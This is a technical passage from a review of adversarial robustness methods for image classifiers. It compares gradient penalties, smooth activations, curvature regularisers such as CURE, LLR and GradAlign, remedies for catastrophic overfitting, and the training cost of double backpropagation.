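The penalty sometimes works on ReLU networks. The penalised ReLU networks of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues matched PGD training at perturbations of about 1.3/255, and those of Finlay and Oberman gained about 40 percentage points of robust accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

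Finlay and Oberman used the finite-difference penalty, whose step of length h can cross a kink. Suppose the earlier unit, with a = 1 and w = 10, is off at the input and has its kink 0.005 away in the direction of the step. Its exact slope at the input is zero. With h = 0.01, the unit is on at the far end of the step and outputs 0.05, which adds 0.05/0.01 = 5 to the estimated slope. Raising b increases this output by the same amount, so the estimate's derivative with respect to b is 1/0.01 = 100 instead of zero.

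The finite step smooths the kinks without changing the network. For a fixed step direction, the estimated slope changes continuously as a kink moves through the step, so averaging its derivatives over the training images gives the correct derivative of the average. This is not true of the exact penalty on a ReLU network.

However, the step is very short, equivalent to changing every colour value of a CIFAR-10 image by about 0.05/255. Only kinks within that distance affect the estimate, but a network with many thousands of units may have many such kinks.

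The form of the penalty may also have helped. Finlay and Oberman squared the gradient norm, so the penalty's effect on the weights weakens as the gradient shrinks, which does not happen with the plain norm that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used. Since Finlay and Oberman did not report robust accuracies for exact double backpropagation at the same penalty strengths, their results do not show how much of the gain came from the finite step.

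One result of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues might count against their explanation. Their penalised PreActResNet-18 reached 39.60% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but they do not name its activation function. The standard version uses ReLU. If they kept ReLU, a strong exact penalty can work on a ReLU network, at least on small images.

### Smooth activations in adversarial training

Adversarial training also benefits from smooth activations, though it does not need the second derivative. In *Smooth Adversarial Training*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet-50 on single-step attacks of 4/255 and tested it with 200-step PGD at the same size. Replacing ReLU with SiLU raised robust accuracy from 33.0% to 42.3% and clean accuracy from 68.8% to 69.7%.

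Further experiments separated two ways ReLU could do harm. The network always used ReLU to compute its outputs, but some of the gradient calculations used the slope of a sharp version of softplus instead of ReLU's.

| Where training used the smooth slope | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 68.8 | 33.0 |
| In making the attacks | 68.3 | 34.5 |
| In updating the weights | 69.4 | 35.8 |
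| In both | 68.9 | 36.9 |

Using the smooth slope only in the weight updates added 2.8 points, with the network's architecture and the attack method unchanged. ReLU's abrupt change in slope can therefore make weight updates worse even when they involve only first derivatives. The harm should be greater for an exact gradient penalty, because its updates are missing a whole term.

Further experiments support smoothness as the cause. Unlike ReLU, many smooth activations give nonzero outputs for negative inputs, which might have been the real advantage. Xie and colleagues designed a smooth function that is zero for all negative inputs, and networks using it still reached 40.3% robust accuracy. They also varied ELU, an activation that is smooth at one setting of its parameter and has a kink at others. Robust accuracy fell from 41.1% to 33.2% as the kink became sharper. It fell by at most 0.5 points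 in a version that stayed smooth as the parameter changed.

The benefit of smooth activations depends on the training set-up. On CIFAR-10, softplus, GELU and the new function improved on ReLU by 0.7 to 2.3 points, but SiLU and ELU did significantly worse. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (2022) mentions another study of adversarial training whose results also favoured smooth activations. Switching from ReLU to SiLU in adversarial training on ImageNet added 1.8 points for Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues and 9.3 for Xie and colleagues, who used a weaker training attack and a different optimiser. The 23-point effect on the gradient penalty could vary as much between training set-ups.

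Results from single-step training suggest that the penalty fails on ReLU networks because it relies on exact differentiation. To first order, single-step training minimises the same objective as the gradient penalty, and it gave 33.0% robust accuracy on a ReLU network trained with a non-adaptive optimiser. The main difference is that it evaluates the loss at a finite distance, here 4/255, so the attack can cross many kinks and no second derivative is needed. This evidence is not conclusive, because at that distance single-step training also responds to higher-order terms that the penalty ignores.

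### Which older failures were due to the networks?

The explanation depends on how each network failed. If clean accuracy collapses or the gradients stay large, as with the penalised ReLU ResNet-50, the optimiser has failed to minimise the penalised loss, and the result is weak evidence about the first-order approximation. If a network does well on clean images and has small gradients but still fails under attack, the approximation is more likely to be the cause.

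Some older results remain ambiguous. Finlay and Oberman's ImageNet network did badly at 8/255, but it used ReLU, a penalty suited to ℓ2 attacks, and a finite-difference step equivalent to only about 0.007/255 per colour value, any of which could have limited its robustness. Gomes penalised the derivatives of the logits and obtained 10% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. If those networks used ReLU, the penalty had no influence on their biases, so their poor results may be weak evidence of how the same penalty would perform on a smooth network.

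ReLU cannot explain the shortfall that remains on smooth networks. At a perturbation size of 4/255, penalised networks trail adversarially trained ones by 2.6 points on ResNet-50 with GELU, 2.8 with SiLU and 4.5 on Swin-B. On Swin-B, a stronger penalty closed little of this gap. The objection about perturbation size therefore still partly holds for smooth networks.

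## Can controlling curvature extend the protection, and at what price?

Penalising the linearisation error as well as the gradient extends the protection to larger perturbations. The clearest evidence comes from CIFAR-10 at 16/255, where single-step adversarial training collapses to 0% robust accuracy on its own, averages 14% with a gradient penalty and reaches 29% with a penalty on changes in the gradient's direction. The extra computation varies widely between methods. Those that search for the point where the linear approximation of the loss is least accurate need at least as much computation as adversarial training with a few attack steps. Some later methods keep the loss nearly linear with almost no extra computation, but they train on attacked images, so their success may not carry over to a penalty that uses only clean images.

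### Penalising the curvature itself

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proposed a curvature penalty, known as CURE, that compares the gradient at two points. Training computes the gradient at the clean image, takes one step in the direction of an attack, computes the gradient again and penalises the difference. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, write the penalty as

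λ‖∇ℓ(x + δ) − ∇ℓ(x)‖₂²,

where δ is the FGSM perturbation. If the loss is linear between the two points, the gradients are equal and the penalty is zero, however steep the loss is. According to Qin and colleagues, one direction is enough because curvature tends to be highest along the gradient. CURE needs no search, but the weight update has to differentiate two input gradients instead of one, which is roughly twice the work of a plain gradient penalty.

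The linear classifier from the earlier sections shows what CURE adds to a plain gradient penalty. The slope of its loss is 3.6 at the clean image and 181 after an attack of 8/255, a difference of about 178. Multiplying the logits by ten almost eliminates the plain penalty but raises the slope at the attacked image to 2,000, which CURE penalises heavily.

CURE has proved less robust than adversarial training under stronger attacks, although Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues claimed the two were on par. Under the strongest attack that Qin and colleagues ran on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the published CURE network kept 37.57% accuracy, compared with 44.54% for a published adversarially trained network. Retraining with both methods, using softplus activations and a different learning-rate schedule, raised these figures to 45.43% and 48.79% and roughly halved the gap.

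Mustafa and colleagues penalise the Hessian more directly. Their Cross-Hölder regularisation works on margins, the differences between the correct class's logit and each other logit. For every wrong class, it penalises the norm of the margin's gradient plus the norm of the margin's Hessian. The Hessian of a CIFAR-10 image would have 3,072² entries, or about 9.4 million, so the method never builds it. It uses the fact that multiplying a Hessian by a vector costs about as much as ordinary backpropagation:

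1. Start with a random vector v of length one for each wrong class.
2. Change v so that the product of the Hessian and v gets longer, then rescale v to length one. Repeat this ten times.
3. Hold v fixed and update the weights to shorten the product.

This means 90 search steps per image for each weight update with ten classes, and would mean 9,990 with ImageNet's thousand. The method also penalises the Hessian only at the clean image, although the bound it is based on depends on the largest Hessian anywhere within reach of the attack. In a ReLU network, the Hessian term would have no effect because the margins have zero second derivatives almost everywhere.

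Mustafa and colleagues tested the method only on MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. On MNIST, it beat a penalty on the margins' gradients alone once perturbations were larger than 4.0, presumably in Euclidean length. On Fashion-MNIST, it again beat the gradient-only penalty but did worse than adversarial training for perturbations up to 4.0. These tests support the theory but don't show whether the method would be practical on photographs.

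An alternative that takes less computation is to penalise an upper bound on curvature. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) derives a bound that holds for all inputs. If no layer can amplify a change to its input, the bound is the sum of the layers' curvature constants, and training needs no search. The published comparison of certified radii uses a six-layer network.

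### Searching for the worst prediction

Local linearity regularisation (LLR), by Qin and colleagues, penalises the linearisation error at a finite distance. Its training loss is

ℓ(x) + λγ(ε, x) + μ|δ\* · ∇ℓ(x)|,

where γ is again the largest linearisation error within the allowed region and δ\* is the perturbation where that error occurs. For each batch of images, training does the following:

1. Compute the loss and its gradient at the clean image.
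2. Start from a random perturbation within the allowed size.
3. Take a few gradient steps that increase the gap between the true loss and the gradient's prediction, pulling the perturbation back into the allowed region after each step.
4. Add two penalties to the clean loss: the gap at the final perturbation, and the size of the change that the gradient predicts there. Then update the weights.

Each step of LLR's search requires the same computation as a PGD step, one forward and one backward pass. LLR searches for the perturbation where the loss differs most from its linear approximation, whereas PGD searches for the one where the loss is highest.

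The two penalties come from the inequality in the section on linearisation error, which bounds the loss after an attack by the clean loss plus a first-order term plus γ. In the linear classifier, doubling the logits reduces the first-order change at 8/255 from 0.11 to 0.004 without moving the decision boundary. But it also raises γ from 2.2 to 4.6, so a network cannot lower the γ penalty by scaling up its logits.

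Both terms seem useful. Without the gradient term, robust accuracy fell from 51.13% to 49.38% on CIFAR-10 and from 47.0% to 41.3% on ImageNet. Qin and colleagues did not test the gradient term without γ, so their experiments do not show how much the linearity penalty adds to a gradient penalty.

### What LLR achieved on ImageNet

Qin and colleagues trained a ResNet-152 with softplus activations on ImageNet and compared it with two adversarially trained networks, one of which has extra layers that filter noise out of its internal signals. The table gives accuracies in percent. The attack was PGD with 200 steps and 20 random starts.

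| Training on ImageNet | Perturbation size | Inner steps | Clean images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 4/255 | 30 | 69.2 | 39.7 |
| Adversarial with denoising layers | 4/255 | 30 | 69.7 | 38.9 |
| LLR | 4/255 | 2 | 72.7 | 47.0 |
| Adversarial | 16/255 | 30 | 64.1 | 6.3 |
| Adversarial with denoising layers | 16/255 | 30 | 66.8 | 7.5 |
| LLR | 16/255 | 10 | 51.2 | 6.1 |

At 4/255, LLR was better on both clean and attacked images. At 16/255, every method stayed below 8% accuracy under attack, and LLR lost far more clean accuracy than the others. Qin and colleagues suspect that a perturbation of 16/255 is too large for ImageNet. In one of their examples, the attack removed the kerb next to a bobsled and added faint shapes to the white background, so a person would notice the change.

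These evaluations date from 2019 and used only 1,000 images. The sampling error on each accuracy near 40% or 47% is about 1.6 percentage points, so the 7.3-point lead at 4/255 is unlikely to be luck, but the differences at 16/255 could be. Later networks have done better. At 4/255, both Swin-B networks of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues kept more than half their accuracy under AutoAttack, and the gradient-penalised one used no linearity term. The architectures are too different for this to show that the linearity term is useless.

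Training on 128 TPUv3 cores (Google's chips for machine learning) took 7 hours with LLR and 36 hours with adversarial training, or 896 core-hours compared with 4,608. A rough count of network passes shows that most of the saving comes from replacing 30 inner steps with 2. Adversarial training takes two passes for each attack step and two for the weight update, or 62 passes with 30 steps. LLR takes about 11: five for the part that involves the clean gradient, four for the search and two for the loss at the perturbed image. Adversarial training therefore takes about 5.6 times as many passes, close to the measured 5.1-fold difference in training time.

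By the same count, adversarial training with three PGD steps takes only eight passes. LLR needs less computation than training with a 30-step attack, but not less than training with the short attacks researchers now use.

On CIFAR-10, LLR needed 10 or 15 search steps for its best results, or roughly 27 to 37 passes. On the larger of two networks, it reached 52.81% accuracy at 8/255, compared with 49.79% for adversarial training. Against a weaker attack, adversarial training did better, with 57.94% compared with 56.44% for LLR. The result for LLR later held up under AutoAttack. But in a separate experiment by Qin and colleagues, adversarial training reached 45.91% with 4 steps and 46.14% with 16, using about 10 passes instead of 34. A long search may therefore improve robustness less than its extra computation suggests.

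### Why single-step adversarial training collapses

The same linearisation error explains a well-known failure of adversarial training with few attack steps. Qin and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on PGD attacks of size 8/255 with different numbers of steps. With one or two steps, the networks had 84% accuracy on clean images and 0% under a strong attack, and γ was around 10. With four or more steps, γ was around 0.1 and robust accuracy was about 46%.

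With ten classes, a cross-entropy loss above log 10, or about 2.3, always means that the network has misclassified the input, so an error of 10 is very large. A network with γ near 10 can therefore have a low loss and a tiny gradient at an image and still misclassify an input within 8/255 of it.

Like the gradient penalty, single-step training depends on the gradient at the clean image predicting the loss further away well, because it uses that gradient to choose the single perturbed point where it evaluates the loss. Training can lower the loss at that point by bending the loss surface so that the gradient no longer leads to the worst perturbation. The training loss is then low, but other perturbations still produce a high loss.

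FGSM training can suddenly lose its robustness to iterative attacks such as PGD, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked it in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. For the first 22 or so passes through the data, FGSM training at 8/255 worked well, and PGD raised the average loss by at most 5% more than FGSM did. Then, within one pass, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

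They measured local linearity by gradient alignment, the average cosine of the angle between the gradient at an image and the gradient at the same image after adding random noise of up to ε per coordinate. The cosine is one when the gradients point in the same direction and about zero when they are unrelated. During the collapse, alignment dropped from 0.95 to 0.05.

The cause was visible in a network with a single layer of four filters, which collapsed in the same way. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplifies noise, so slight noise switched on many of its ReLUs and changed the gradient. Setting this filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks.

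Wong, Rice and Kolter introduced a popular remedy, which starts the FGSM step from a random point within the allowed region. This raised the largest workable perturbation size on CIFAR-10 from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was again 0%. Wong and colleagues thought the random start helped by making the attacks more varied, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion argue that it only makes them shorter. At the recommended settings, the perturbation has the same average Euclidean length as a plain FGSM step of about 7/255 instead of 8/255. Training on plain steps of 7/255 gave almost the same robust accuracy (45.35% and 45.60%). So the random start works mainly by keeping the attack closer to the image, where the gradient is more accurate, and not by making the gradient accurate further out.

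### Restoring linearity with GradAlign

GradAlign, the method that Andriushchenko and Flammarion propose, adds a penalty for poor gradient alignment to FGSM training:

λ[1 − cos(∇ℓ(x), ∇ℓ(x + η))],

where η is random noise of up to ε per coordinate. It needs no search, but the weight update must differentiate input gradients, so it uses double backpropagation. On an Nvidia V100 graphics processor, this made training about three times slower. Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, put the slowdown at three to four times.

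Unlike a gradient penalty or CURE, GradAlign does not depend on the gradient's length. In the linear classifier, the gradient always points the same way, so the penalty is zero whatever the size of the logits. A zero penalty is reasonable here because FGSM already finds the worst perturbation for a linear classifier. GradAlign's role is only to make the attack reliable, and training on the attacked images is what makes the model robust.

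The table compares average robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent, under PGD with 50 steps and ten random starts. The last row comes from Niu and colleagues, who used the same network and attack. The compute figures for PGD training come from counting passes.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Cost relative to FGSM training | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| FGSM with random start | 1 | 45.10 | 0.00 |
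| FGSM with gradient penalty (squared ℓ2) | not reported | 46.69 | 13.64 |
| FGSM with CURE | not reported | 47.25 | 25.38 |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 3 | 47.58 | 28.88 |
| PGD-2 | 1.5 | 48.43 | 9.92 |
| PGD-10 | 5.5 | 50.04 | 33.24 |
| FGSM on noisy images | 1 | 48.16 | 29.40 |

This is the best available test of whether curvature control extends the range of a gradient penalty. At 8/255, the gradient penalty prevents the collapse almost as well as CURE and GradAlign. At 16/255, it is unreliable, with a standard deviation of 11 points across five training runs, whereas CURE and GradAlign stay within a point of their averages. At this larger size, the gradient had to be similar across the region as well as small. The test adds each penalty to FGSM training, so it does not show how a gradient penalty alone would do at 16/255.

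At 8/255, PGD-2 is slightly more robust than GradAlign and needs half the computation. Qin and colleagues got 0% robust accuracy with two steps at this perturbation size, so PGD-2's success depends on tuning. Andriushchenko and Flammarion attribute their better result mainly to the learning-rate schedule, the step size and using plain sign steps instead of the Adam optimiser in the attack.

GradAlign succeeds at 16/255, where PGD-2 is unreliable, but PGD-10 still leads it by 4.4 points. The gap is larger on SVHN, where GradAlign reached 24.04% at 12/255 and PGD-10 reached 38.32%. Even when the gradient reliably points towards damaging perturbations, a longer search finds more damaging ones, and training on them improves robustness.

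On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 trained with plain FGSM did not collapse at small perturbation sizes (2/255, 4/255 and 6/255), and adding GradAlign changed its robust accuracy by less than one percentage point.

### Getting linearity without double backpropagation

The last row of the table comes from Niu and colleagues, who set out to simplify GradAlign. They first replaced the comparison of gradients with a comparison of the network's outputs on two attacked images, one made from the clean image and one from a noisy copy. This halved the training time and worked slightly better. They then dropped the comparison and trained with FGSM on noisy images. Surprisingly, this matched GradAlign at 16/255 under both PGD and AutoAttack (21.24%, compared with 20.56% in the GradAlign experiments), with almost no extra computation.

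Unlike a random start, the noise counts as part of the image, not the perturbation, so it does not shorten the attack. Three standard image augmentations, which cut out or blend parts of images, all gave 0% at 16/255. Niu and colleagues therefore attribute the benefit of noise to better local linearity rather than to more varied training data.

ELLE, by Rocamora, Liu and colleagues (2023), keeps an explicit penalty but removes the gradients from it. It uses the linearity error that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured on their Swin networks:

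[αℓ(x + η₁) + (1 − α)ℓ(x + η₂) − ℓ(x + αη₁ + (1 − α)η₂)]²,

where η₁ and η₂ are random perturbations and α is a random number between 0 and 1. The penalty needs the loss at three points, which adds up to three forward and three backward passes but no double backpropagation. Because it compares losses at a finite distance, it also registers the kinks of a ReLU network. Its weakness is that random points may miss the directions in which an attacker would find the most curvature.

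Another approach is to look for direct signs that the linear approximation has failed. Under this approximation, an FGSM step always raises the loss. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the step lowers the loss on some training images, which means the linearisation error is larger than the first-order term. A few such images appear before catastrophic overfitting begins, and a penalty that limits them prevented the overfitting with negligible extra computation.

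In experiments on a simple network, Sivashankar (2021), *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting*, found that high local linearity might be sufficient to prevent the collapse but is not required. Recent work has also changed the attack instead of the loss surface. *SORA* (2026) lists adaptive step sizes as a family of remedies alongside noise and regularisation. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) replaces the sign step, which moves every coordinate equally, with a step based on an ℓp norm. On CIFAR-10, this gave 49.62% accuracy under AutoAttack with 1.42 times the compute of FGSM training. The same recipe with the ordinary sign step collapsed in one of three training runs and reached 49.34% in the other two, so the ℓp step mainly made training more reliable.

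### The gradient penalty against single-step training

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues compared the gradient penalty with single-step training on a Swin Transformer at 4/255. Single-step training collapsed around the 43rd of 100 passes through the data, despite using a random start, while training with the gradient penalty did not collapse. At pass 57, the single-step network had 52% accuracy under FGSM but 9.78% under PGD with 100 steps. Just before the collapse, its accuracy under a ten-step attack was already 0.8 points lower than that of the network trained with the penalty.

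Since the two methods agree to first order, the difference must come from how they respond to the linearisation error or from details of the optimisation. A likely explanation is that the exact penalty is harder to exploit during training, because turning the gradient in a misleading direction can lower the loss at the FGSM point but does not reduce the gradient's norm. The penalised Swin-B still shows mild gradient masking, but so far this has lowered its robust accuracy by a few points without causing a sudden collapse.

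The comparison favours the penalty somewhat, because a random start is one of the weaker remedies for catastrophic overfitting. Noisy images, GradAlign or ELLE might have kept single-step training stable for all 100 passes.

### How much room is left for a correction?

Single-step adversarial training can be extended to larger perturbations with little extra computation, because adding noise to the images achieves most of what GradAlign does. In experiments by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, the gradient penalty gained only 0.38 points at 4/255 from added noise. This may be because single-step training only needs the gradient to point in the right direction, whereas the penalty relies on it to represent the whole rise in loss.

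Penalising the gradient at images that PGD had already attacked did close the gap, but that network had been adversarially trained first. Its 0.37-point lead over adversarial training alone is hard to interpret because no control had the extra pass of training without the penalty. Its clean accuracy was slightly lower, at 76.62% compared with 77.20%.

This fix also takes more computation than PGD-3 adversarial training. Its three attack steps take six network passes and the gradient penalty takes five, so each update needs about 11 passes instead of eight. Adding ELLE's term to a gradient penalty would also take up to 11. The plain penalty takes only three fewer passes than PGD-3 training, so any correction that adds more than three makes it need more computation than PGD-3. On ImageNet at 4/255, no correction within that limit has yet closed the gap.

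## How much does a gradient penalty add to the cost of training?

Training with an exact gradient penalty takes about 2.5 times as long as ordinary training. This is slower than single-step adversarial training but faster than adversarial training with two or more attack steps. The objection that the penalty is "too expensive" may also refer to memory. The penalty uses more memory than adversarial training with any number of steps, because double backpropagation has to keep intermediate values that the other methods discard.

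### One training step of double backpropagation

A network with two weights, w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 0.5, is enough to show how the method works. The input is x = 1, the hidden unit is h = w₁x, and the output w₂h² is also the loss.

1. Forward pass: the software computes h = 3 and a loss of 4.5. It records each operation, together with the values needed to differentiate it, in a computation graph.
2. Input gradient: backpropagation runs from the loss to the input. The derivative with respect to h is δ = 2w₂h = 3, and the input gradient is g = w₁δ = 9. The software adds these operations to the graph too.
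3. Penalty: the software takes the norm of g, here 9, multiplies it by the penalty's weight and adds the result to the loss.
4. Second differentiation: backpropagation runs from this total back through the operations of step 2 and then those of step 1, until it reaches the weights.

The norm of g = w₁δ depends on w₁ both directly and through δ, which contains h. Each dependence contributes 3 to the derivative with respect to w₁, so the correct derivative is 6. The derivative with respect to w₂ is 18, all of it through δ.

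If the software kept only the number δ = 3 and not the computation that produced it, it would get 3 for w₁ and 0 for w₂, so step 2 has to extend the graph. In PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, the option `create_graph=True` does this.

### Why the computation does not explode

The weight update depends on how every coordinate of the input gradient changes with every weight. For a Swin-B, with 150,528 input coordinates and about 88 million weights, a table of these mixed derivatives would have about 13 trillion entries. The penalty is a single number, so double backpropagation can differentiate it with respect to all the weights at once, without building this table.

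Differentiating an operation in a network takes a small, fixed number of similar operations. For a matrix multiplication, it takes two matrix multiplications. The backward pass therefore takes a constant multiple of the computation in the forward pass. The backward pass consists of the same kinds of operation, so differentiating it multiplies the computation by a constant again. Neither constant grows with the number of weights, layers or pixels.

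Counting the matrix multiplications in a layer with one weight matrix gives a rough estimate of the extra computation. Ordinary training needs three multiplications. The forward pass uses one, and the backward pass uses two, one to pass the derivative to the layer below and one to compute the derivative for the weights. With the penalty, the forward pass uses one and the input gradient uses another, since weight derivatives aren't needed yet. Differentiating these two multiplications takes four more, so the total is six, twice as many as in ordinary training. The actual multiple can be higher because activation functions, normalisation and attention also have second derivatives to compute.

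### Counting network passes

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues count whole network passes, a coarser unit. The forward pass and the input gradient use two of the penalty's five passes, which leaves three for the second differentiation.

PGD with K steps takes 2(K + 1) passes, two for each step and two for the weight update. The table shows both counts, with multiples of ordinary training in brackets.

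| Training | Network passes | Multiplications per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 (1.0) | 3 (1.0) |
| Single-step adversarial (K = 1) | 4 (2.0) | 5 (1.7) |
| Exact gradient penalty | 5 (2.5) | 6 (2.0) |
| PGD-2 | 6 (3.0) | 7 (2.3) |
| PGD-3 | 8 (4.0) | 9 (3.0) |
| PGD-7 | 16 (8.0) | 17 (5.7) |
| PGD-30 | 62 (31.0) | 63 (21.0) |

The counts differ because a backward pass that also computes weight derivatives does twice the work of one that only carries derivatives back to the input. An attack step needs only the input derivatives, so long attacks look like less computation under the multiplication count than under the other count. The penalty adds between one and two attack steps' worth of computation under either count.

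On eight Nvidia V100 graphics processors, in full 32-bit precision, a Swin-B took 0.749 seconds per batch of images with ordinary training, 1.848 seconds with the gradient penalty and 2.943 seconds with PGD-3. The penalty took 2.47 times as long as ordinary training and PGD-3 took 3.93 times as long, both within 2% of the ratios expected from counting passes. The times are averages over three runs that differed by less than 1%.

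Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues did not time shorter attacks, but their figures imply that each attack step adds about 0.73 seconds per batch. A batch would then take about 1.48 seconds with single-step training and 2.21 seconds with PGD-2. Training with the penalty would take 25% longer than single-step training, which can collapse, and 16% less time than PGD-2. The penalty is therefore substantially faster than adversarial training only when the attack has three or more steps.

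PGD-3 took 59% longer per batch than the penalty, and its robust accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255 was 4.5 points higher. Both networks trained for 100 epochs (complete passes through the training images), so the ratio applies to the whole run. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues say a run of this length takes roughly a week on their eight processors. If that refers to adversarial training, the penalty would take a little over four days. Neither figure includes the ordinary training that produced the starting weights. Without those weights, training would have taken 300 epochs, or about three weeks.

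The time per batch can understate how much computation robust training takes, because robust networks may also need more epochs. On CIFAR-10, the same researchers trained the ordinary network for 50 epochs and both robust networks for 300. Judging by the number of passes, the full run with the penalty took 15 times as much computation as ordinary training, and the full run with PGD-3 took 24 times as much. They do not report whether shorter runs would have worked as well.

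### The finite-difference algorithm

Finlay and Oberman avoid differentiating twice by measuring the slope of the loss over a short step. For each batch, training with the squared ℓ2 penalty does the following:

1. Compute the loss ℓ(x) and its input gradient g at each clean image.
2. Divide g by its Euclidean length to get a direction d of length one. If g is zero, set d to zero.
3. Detach d from the computation graph, so that the software treats it as a constant.
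4. Take a step of length h to the point z = x + hd, and compute the loss there.
5. Square the difference quotient [ℓ(z) − ℓ(x)]/h, multiply it by λ, add it to the clean loss and update the weights by ordinary backpropagation.

Detaching d is harmless for small h, although detaching δ gave the wrong derivative in the two-weight example. The difference quotient is approximately g · d, and d is the unit vector that maximises g · d, so a slight change in its direction leaves g · d unchanged to first order. The weights still affect the penalty through the two losses, which the software differentiates.

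For ℓ∞ attacks, d becomes sign(g)/√N, where N is the number of input coordinates. This direction also has length one, and the slope along it is ‖g‖₁/√N. For the gradient (2, −3, 6) from the first section, the slope is 11/√3, or about 6.35. The squared quotient therefore estimates ‖g‖₁²/N. On CIFAR-10, this is 3,072 times smaller than the squared ℓ1 norm, so λ = 1 gives a much weaker penalty than it would on the squared norm itself, unless the code multiplies the result by N. The weight on the square also differs by a factor of two between the published algorithm, which uses λ, and the formula in the text, which uses λ/2.

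The length of the step affects the result. In *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on No-Reference Image Quality Models*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024) used the ℓ1 version on networks that rate a photograph's quality without seeing an undistorted original. They left out the √N, so their h = 0.01 changes every coordinate by 0.01. For a 224 × 224 colour image, the Euclidean length of this step is 388 times that of Finlay and Oberman's.

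Liu and colleagues tried four values of h with one of these networks. An FGSM attack typically changed the undefended network's ratings, which run from 0 to 100, by 32.8 points. Training with the penalty reduced this to 28.8 points at h = 0.1, 19.1 at h = 0.01 and 7.4 at h = 0.001. The smallest h also lowered the rank correlation between the network's ratings of unattacked photographs and human ratings, from 0.856 at h = 0.01 to 0.788.

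### Is the finite-difference version faster?

Finlay and Oberman found finite differences about 10% faster than double backpropagation on networks for MNIST digits and about 50% faster on networks for CIFAR-10. Both methods need five passes. For finite differences, these are a forward pass and an input gradient at x, a forward pass at z, and a backward pass to the weights from each of the two losses. Finite differences need seven multiplications per layer, compared with six for double backpropagation, so they were probably faster because the software ran ordinary backpropagation more efficiently than second derivatives.

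They report training times in hours for whole runs. They trained the CIFAR-10 networks on one GeForce GTX 1080 Ti, a consumer graphics card, and the ImageNet networks on four graphics processors.

| Dataset | Training | Hours | Relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 2.06 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Squared ℓ1 penalty, λ = 0.1 | 5.22 | 2.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Squared ℓ1 penalty, λ = 1 | 5.15 | 2.5 |
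| CIFAR-10 | PGD-7 at 2/255 | 10.82 | 5.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD-7 at 8/255 | 12.10 | 5.9 |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 20.30 | 1.0 |
| ImageNet | Squared ℓ2 penalty, λ = 0.1 | 32.60 | 1.6 |
| ImageNet | Squared ℓ2 penalty, λ = 1 | 33.87 | 1.7 |

On CIFAR-10, training with the penalty took less than half as long as seven-step adversarial training (PGD-7). The two PGD-7 runs do the same amount of arithmetic per batch but differ by 12% in time, so small differences in this table mean little. PGD-7 took 5.3 to 5.9 times as long as ordinary training, which is much closer to the ratio of 5.7 expected from counting multiplications than to the ratio of 8 expected from counting passes.

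Comparing the penalty with seven-step PGD favours the penalty. If each of the seven steps added the same amount of time, PGD-3 would have taken about 6 hours on the same card and PGD-2 just under 5. The finite-difference penalty took a little over 5 hours, so it would have been slightly slower than PGD-2.

Exact double backpropagation would have been even slower. If "50% faster" means one and a half times the speed, it would have taken almost 8 hours, which is nearly four times as long as ordinary training and about as long as PGD-4 would have taken. Finlay and Oberman therefore had a practical reason to avoid it in 2019, even though it needs no more passes than their method. On the Swin-B, this overhead had largely disappeared, since the measured time matched the pass count.

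For ImageNet, Finlay and Oberman write that the penalty needs "only 50% more training time" than ordinary training, but their table shows increases of 61% for λ = 0.1 and 67% for λ = 1. Both are much smaller than the 150% increase on CIFAR-10. Part of the ImageNet time may have gone on work that the penalty does not affect, such as loading and resizing images. If the penalty multiplied only the time spent on network passes, and did so by 2.5, the overall factor on CIFAR-10, this other work would have taken about 11 of the 20.3 hours of ordinary training.

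For adversarial training on ImageNet, they cite two earlier projects that they say needed dozens or hundreds of graphics processors for more than a week. Training with the gradient penalty took 33 hours on four processors, but much of this difference would disappear if adversarial training used an attack of only two or three steps.

### Penalising the full Jacobian

The gradient penalty is considered slow partly because of a related penalty on the Jacobian of the logits, which does need far more computation. Backpropagation differentiates one number at a time, so computing the exact Jacobian of a network with C classes takes C backward passes, and training then has to differentiate through all of them. This requires C + 1 times as many multiplications as ordinary training, or 11 times as many for CIFAR-10 and 1,001 times as many for ImageNet.

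According to *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida, 2019), the amount of computation required limited the use of Jacobian penalties for years. Gu and Rigazio proposed the full Jacobian penalty as a defence in 2014, but penalised each layer's derivatives separately to reduce computation. Sokolić and colleagues implemented the exact version in 2017, but used the layer-by-layer version for a task with many classes. Penalising each layer constrains a network more tightly than penalising the network as a whole, and several researchers found that it lowered accuracy on clean data.

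A penalty on the gradient of the loss avoids this problem because the loss combines all the logits into one number. The input gradient of the loss takes a single backward pass, regardless of the number of classes.

Hoffman and colleagues also use a single backward pass, to estimate ‖J‖², the sum of the squares of all the Jacobian's entries. For each image, they draw a random unit vector v with C entries and compute the input gradient of v · f(x), where f(x) is the vector of logits. The squared length of this gradient, multiplied by C, equals ‖J‖² on average over v.

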